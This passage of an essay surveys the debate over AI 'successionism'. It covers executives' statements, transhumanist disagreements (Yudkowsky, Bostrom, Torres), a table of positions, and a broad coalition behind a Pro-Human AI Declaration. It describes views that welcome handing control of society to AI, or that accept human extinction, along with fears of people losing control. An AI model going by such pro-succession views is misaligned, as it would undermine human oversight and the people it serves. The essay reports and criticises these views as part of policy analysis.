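Rival companies took the chance to look more humane. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea terrible. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so it is hard to tell their philosophies apart by their products.

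Dean Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that some people there welcome the prospect and others don't. In political argument, a researcher who predicts that people will lose control can often sound like one who wants it to happen. Ball works for a competitor, but his team studies the question. He explained in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that the team's purpose is to ask how a free society can preserve individual rights and agency.

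People could also lose control without anyone wanting it, and removing every successionist from AI companies wouldn't prevent that kind of loss. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more because AI systems will run them in ways people can't follow.

### Transhumanists who want people to survive

Transhumanists, whose movement critics most often blame for these ideas, disagree among themselves about succession. The positions in this dispute are easier to tell apart side by side:

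| Position | Do people survive? | Who governs? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist succession | Not necessarily | The most capable AIs | Sutton |
| Utilitarian succession | Not necessarily | AIs, for the sake of total wellbeing | The reasoning Hendrycks fears |
| Handing over government | Yes, in intention | AIs that judge better than people | Adelstein |
| Automating tasks | Yes | People | Amodei, by his own account |
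| Enhancement | Yes, in altered form | People | Yudkowsky |

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and he also wants people to become more intelligent so that they can solve the alignment problem before anyone tries again. He has suggested gene therapy for adults as one method, though he admits it is a long shot. The halt would have to come first, because enhancement would probably take decades and superintelligence might arrive sooner.

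He and Nate Soares are also among successionism's harsher critics. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book, cites Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page as examples of people in the industry who would accept human extinction. It recounts a quarrel in which Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring people over digital life. Other transhumanists share their caution. Vitalik Buterin hopes people will merge with machines but would still consider a global pause. Bostrom has warned of a future full of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

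Émile Torres thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres describes longtermism as libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, built on utilitarian foundations. Although Torres has attacked other safety advocates, Hendrycks quotes a passage in which Torres says that longtermism might involve replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species.

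Torres has a point about the very long run. If every generation chose to alter its children a little, in a thousand years there might be nobody we would recognise as human, even though nobody had died to bring that about. A brain implant that gradually took over most of a person's thinking would raise the same difficulty within one lifetime. Unlike in succession, people would consent to each step and could stop. That won't much comfort voters who value the human form itself, but it matters a great deal to anyone who objects to successionism mainly because it might kill them.

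An early interest in transhumanism is a poor guide to what someone thinks about succession. Torres cites a *New York Times* profile that describes Amodei in 2007 as excited by Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and telling a friend that the singularity could come in their lifetimes. An admirer of Kurzweil also set David Krueger on the path to warning about extinction.

### New allies and what they cost

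Advocates who break with these circles need other partners, and many have found them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) demands that people stay in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations have endorsed it, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and unions of teachers and of actors. The Congress of Christian Leaders and an interfaith forum signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies and several parents' groups. Three AI safety groups, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, also signed. So did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which means at least one group from the ethics side of the old split between AI ethics and AI safety joined.

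Such allies can reach people AI researchers can't. In the week of the Axios dispute, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". That argument would sound strange coming from MIRI, but a church can make it to its members without explaining an intelligence explosion.

The demand to keep people in charge is so broad that its signatories can interpret it differently. ControlAI might take it to mean banning superintelligence, while a teachers' union might take it to mean that software shouldn't mark essays. The 2015 open letter on beneficial AI had the same weakness. These disagreements will surface when a legislature has money or time for only one of the signatories' causes.

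A second drawback is partisan distrust. The declaration's endorsers include Progressive Democrats of America and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which could make it harder to convince Ted Cruz that AI safety isn't a plan to censor speech. Humans First couldn't keep left and right working together, but a declaration avoids that problem because its signers don't have to work together. Allies on the left may also hear from Torres, who is founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL ideas and hopes to influence young progressives in the new Congress.

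The alliance could also put off scientists. The 39% of AI researchers who favoured faster progress in the 2023 AI Impacts survey don't necessarily object to human control, but they may object to partners who see little good in the technology. Safety-minded transhumanists have a sharper problem, because religious and family groups that help Yudkowsky win a halt might well oppose the genetic enhancement he wants to pursue during it. Research on whether AIs can suffer could also become harder to defend to partners who believe only people matter.

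Direct evidence on this is scarce. The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement accusing the company of taking severe risks. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two months after Hendrycks's essay, his centre could evidently still attract eminent scientists. But they were endorsing a criticism of one company's conduct and may never have read his views on utilitarians, and nobody knows who refused to sign.

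A fairly inexpensive survey could measure whether the new allies reduce AI researchers' support for the declaration. All the researchers would see its demand, but half would see only the safety groups' names and half would see the full list of endorsers. The results would have to separate researchers who want faster progress from the rest. If the full list lowered support by 10 points among the 39% who want faster progress and raised it by 6 or 7 points among everyone else, average support would hardly change, and the alliance would seem to have lost no supporters.
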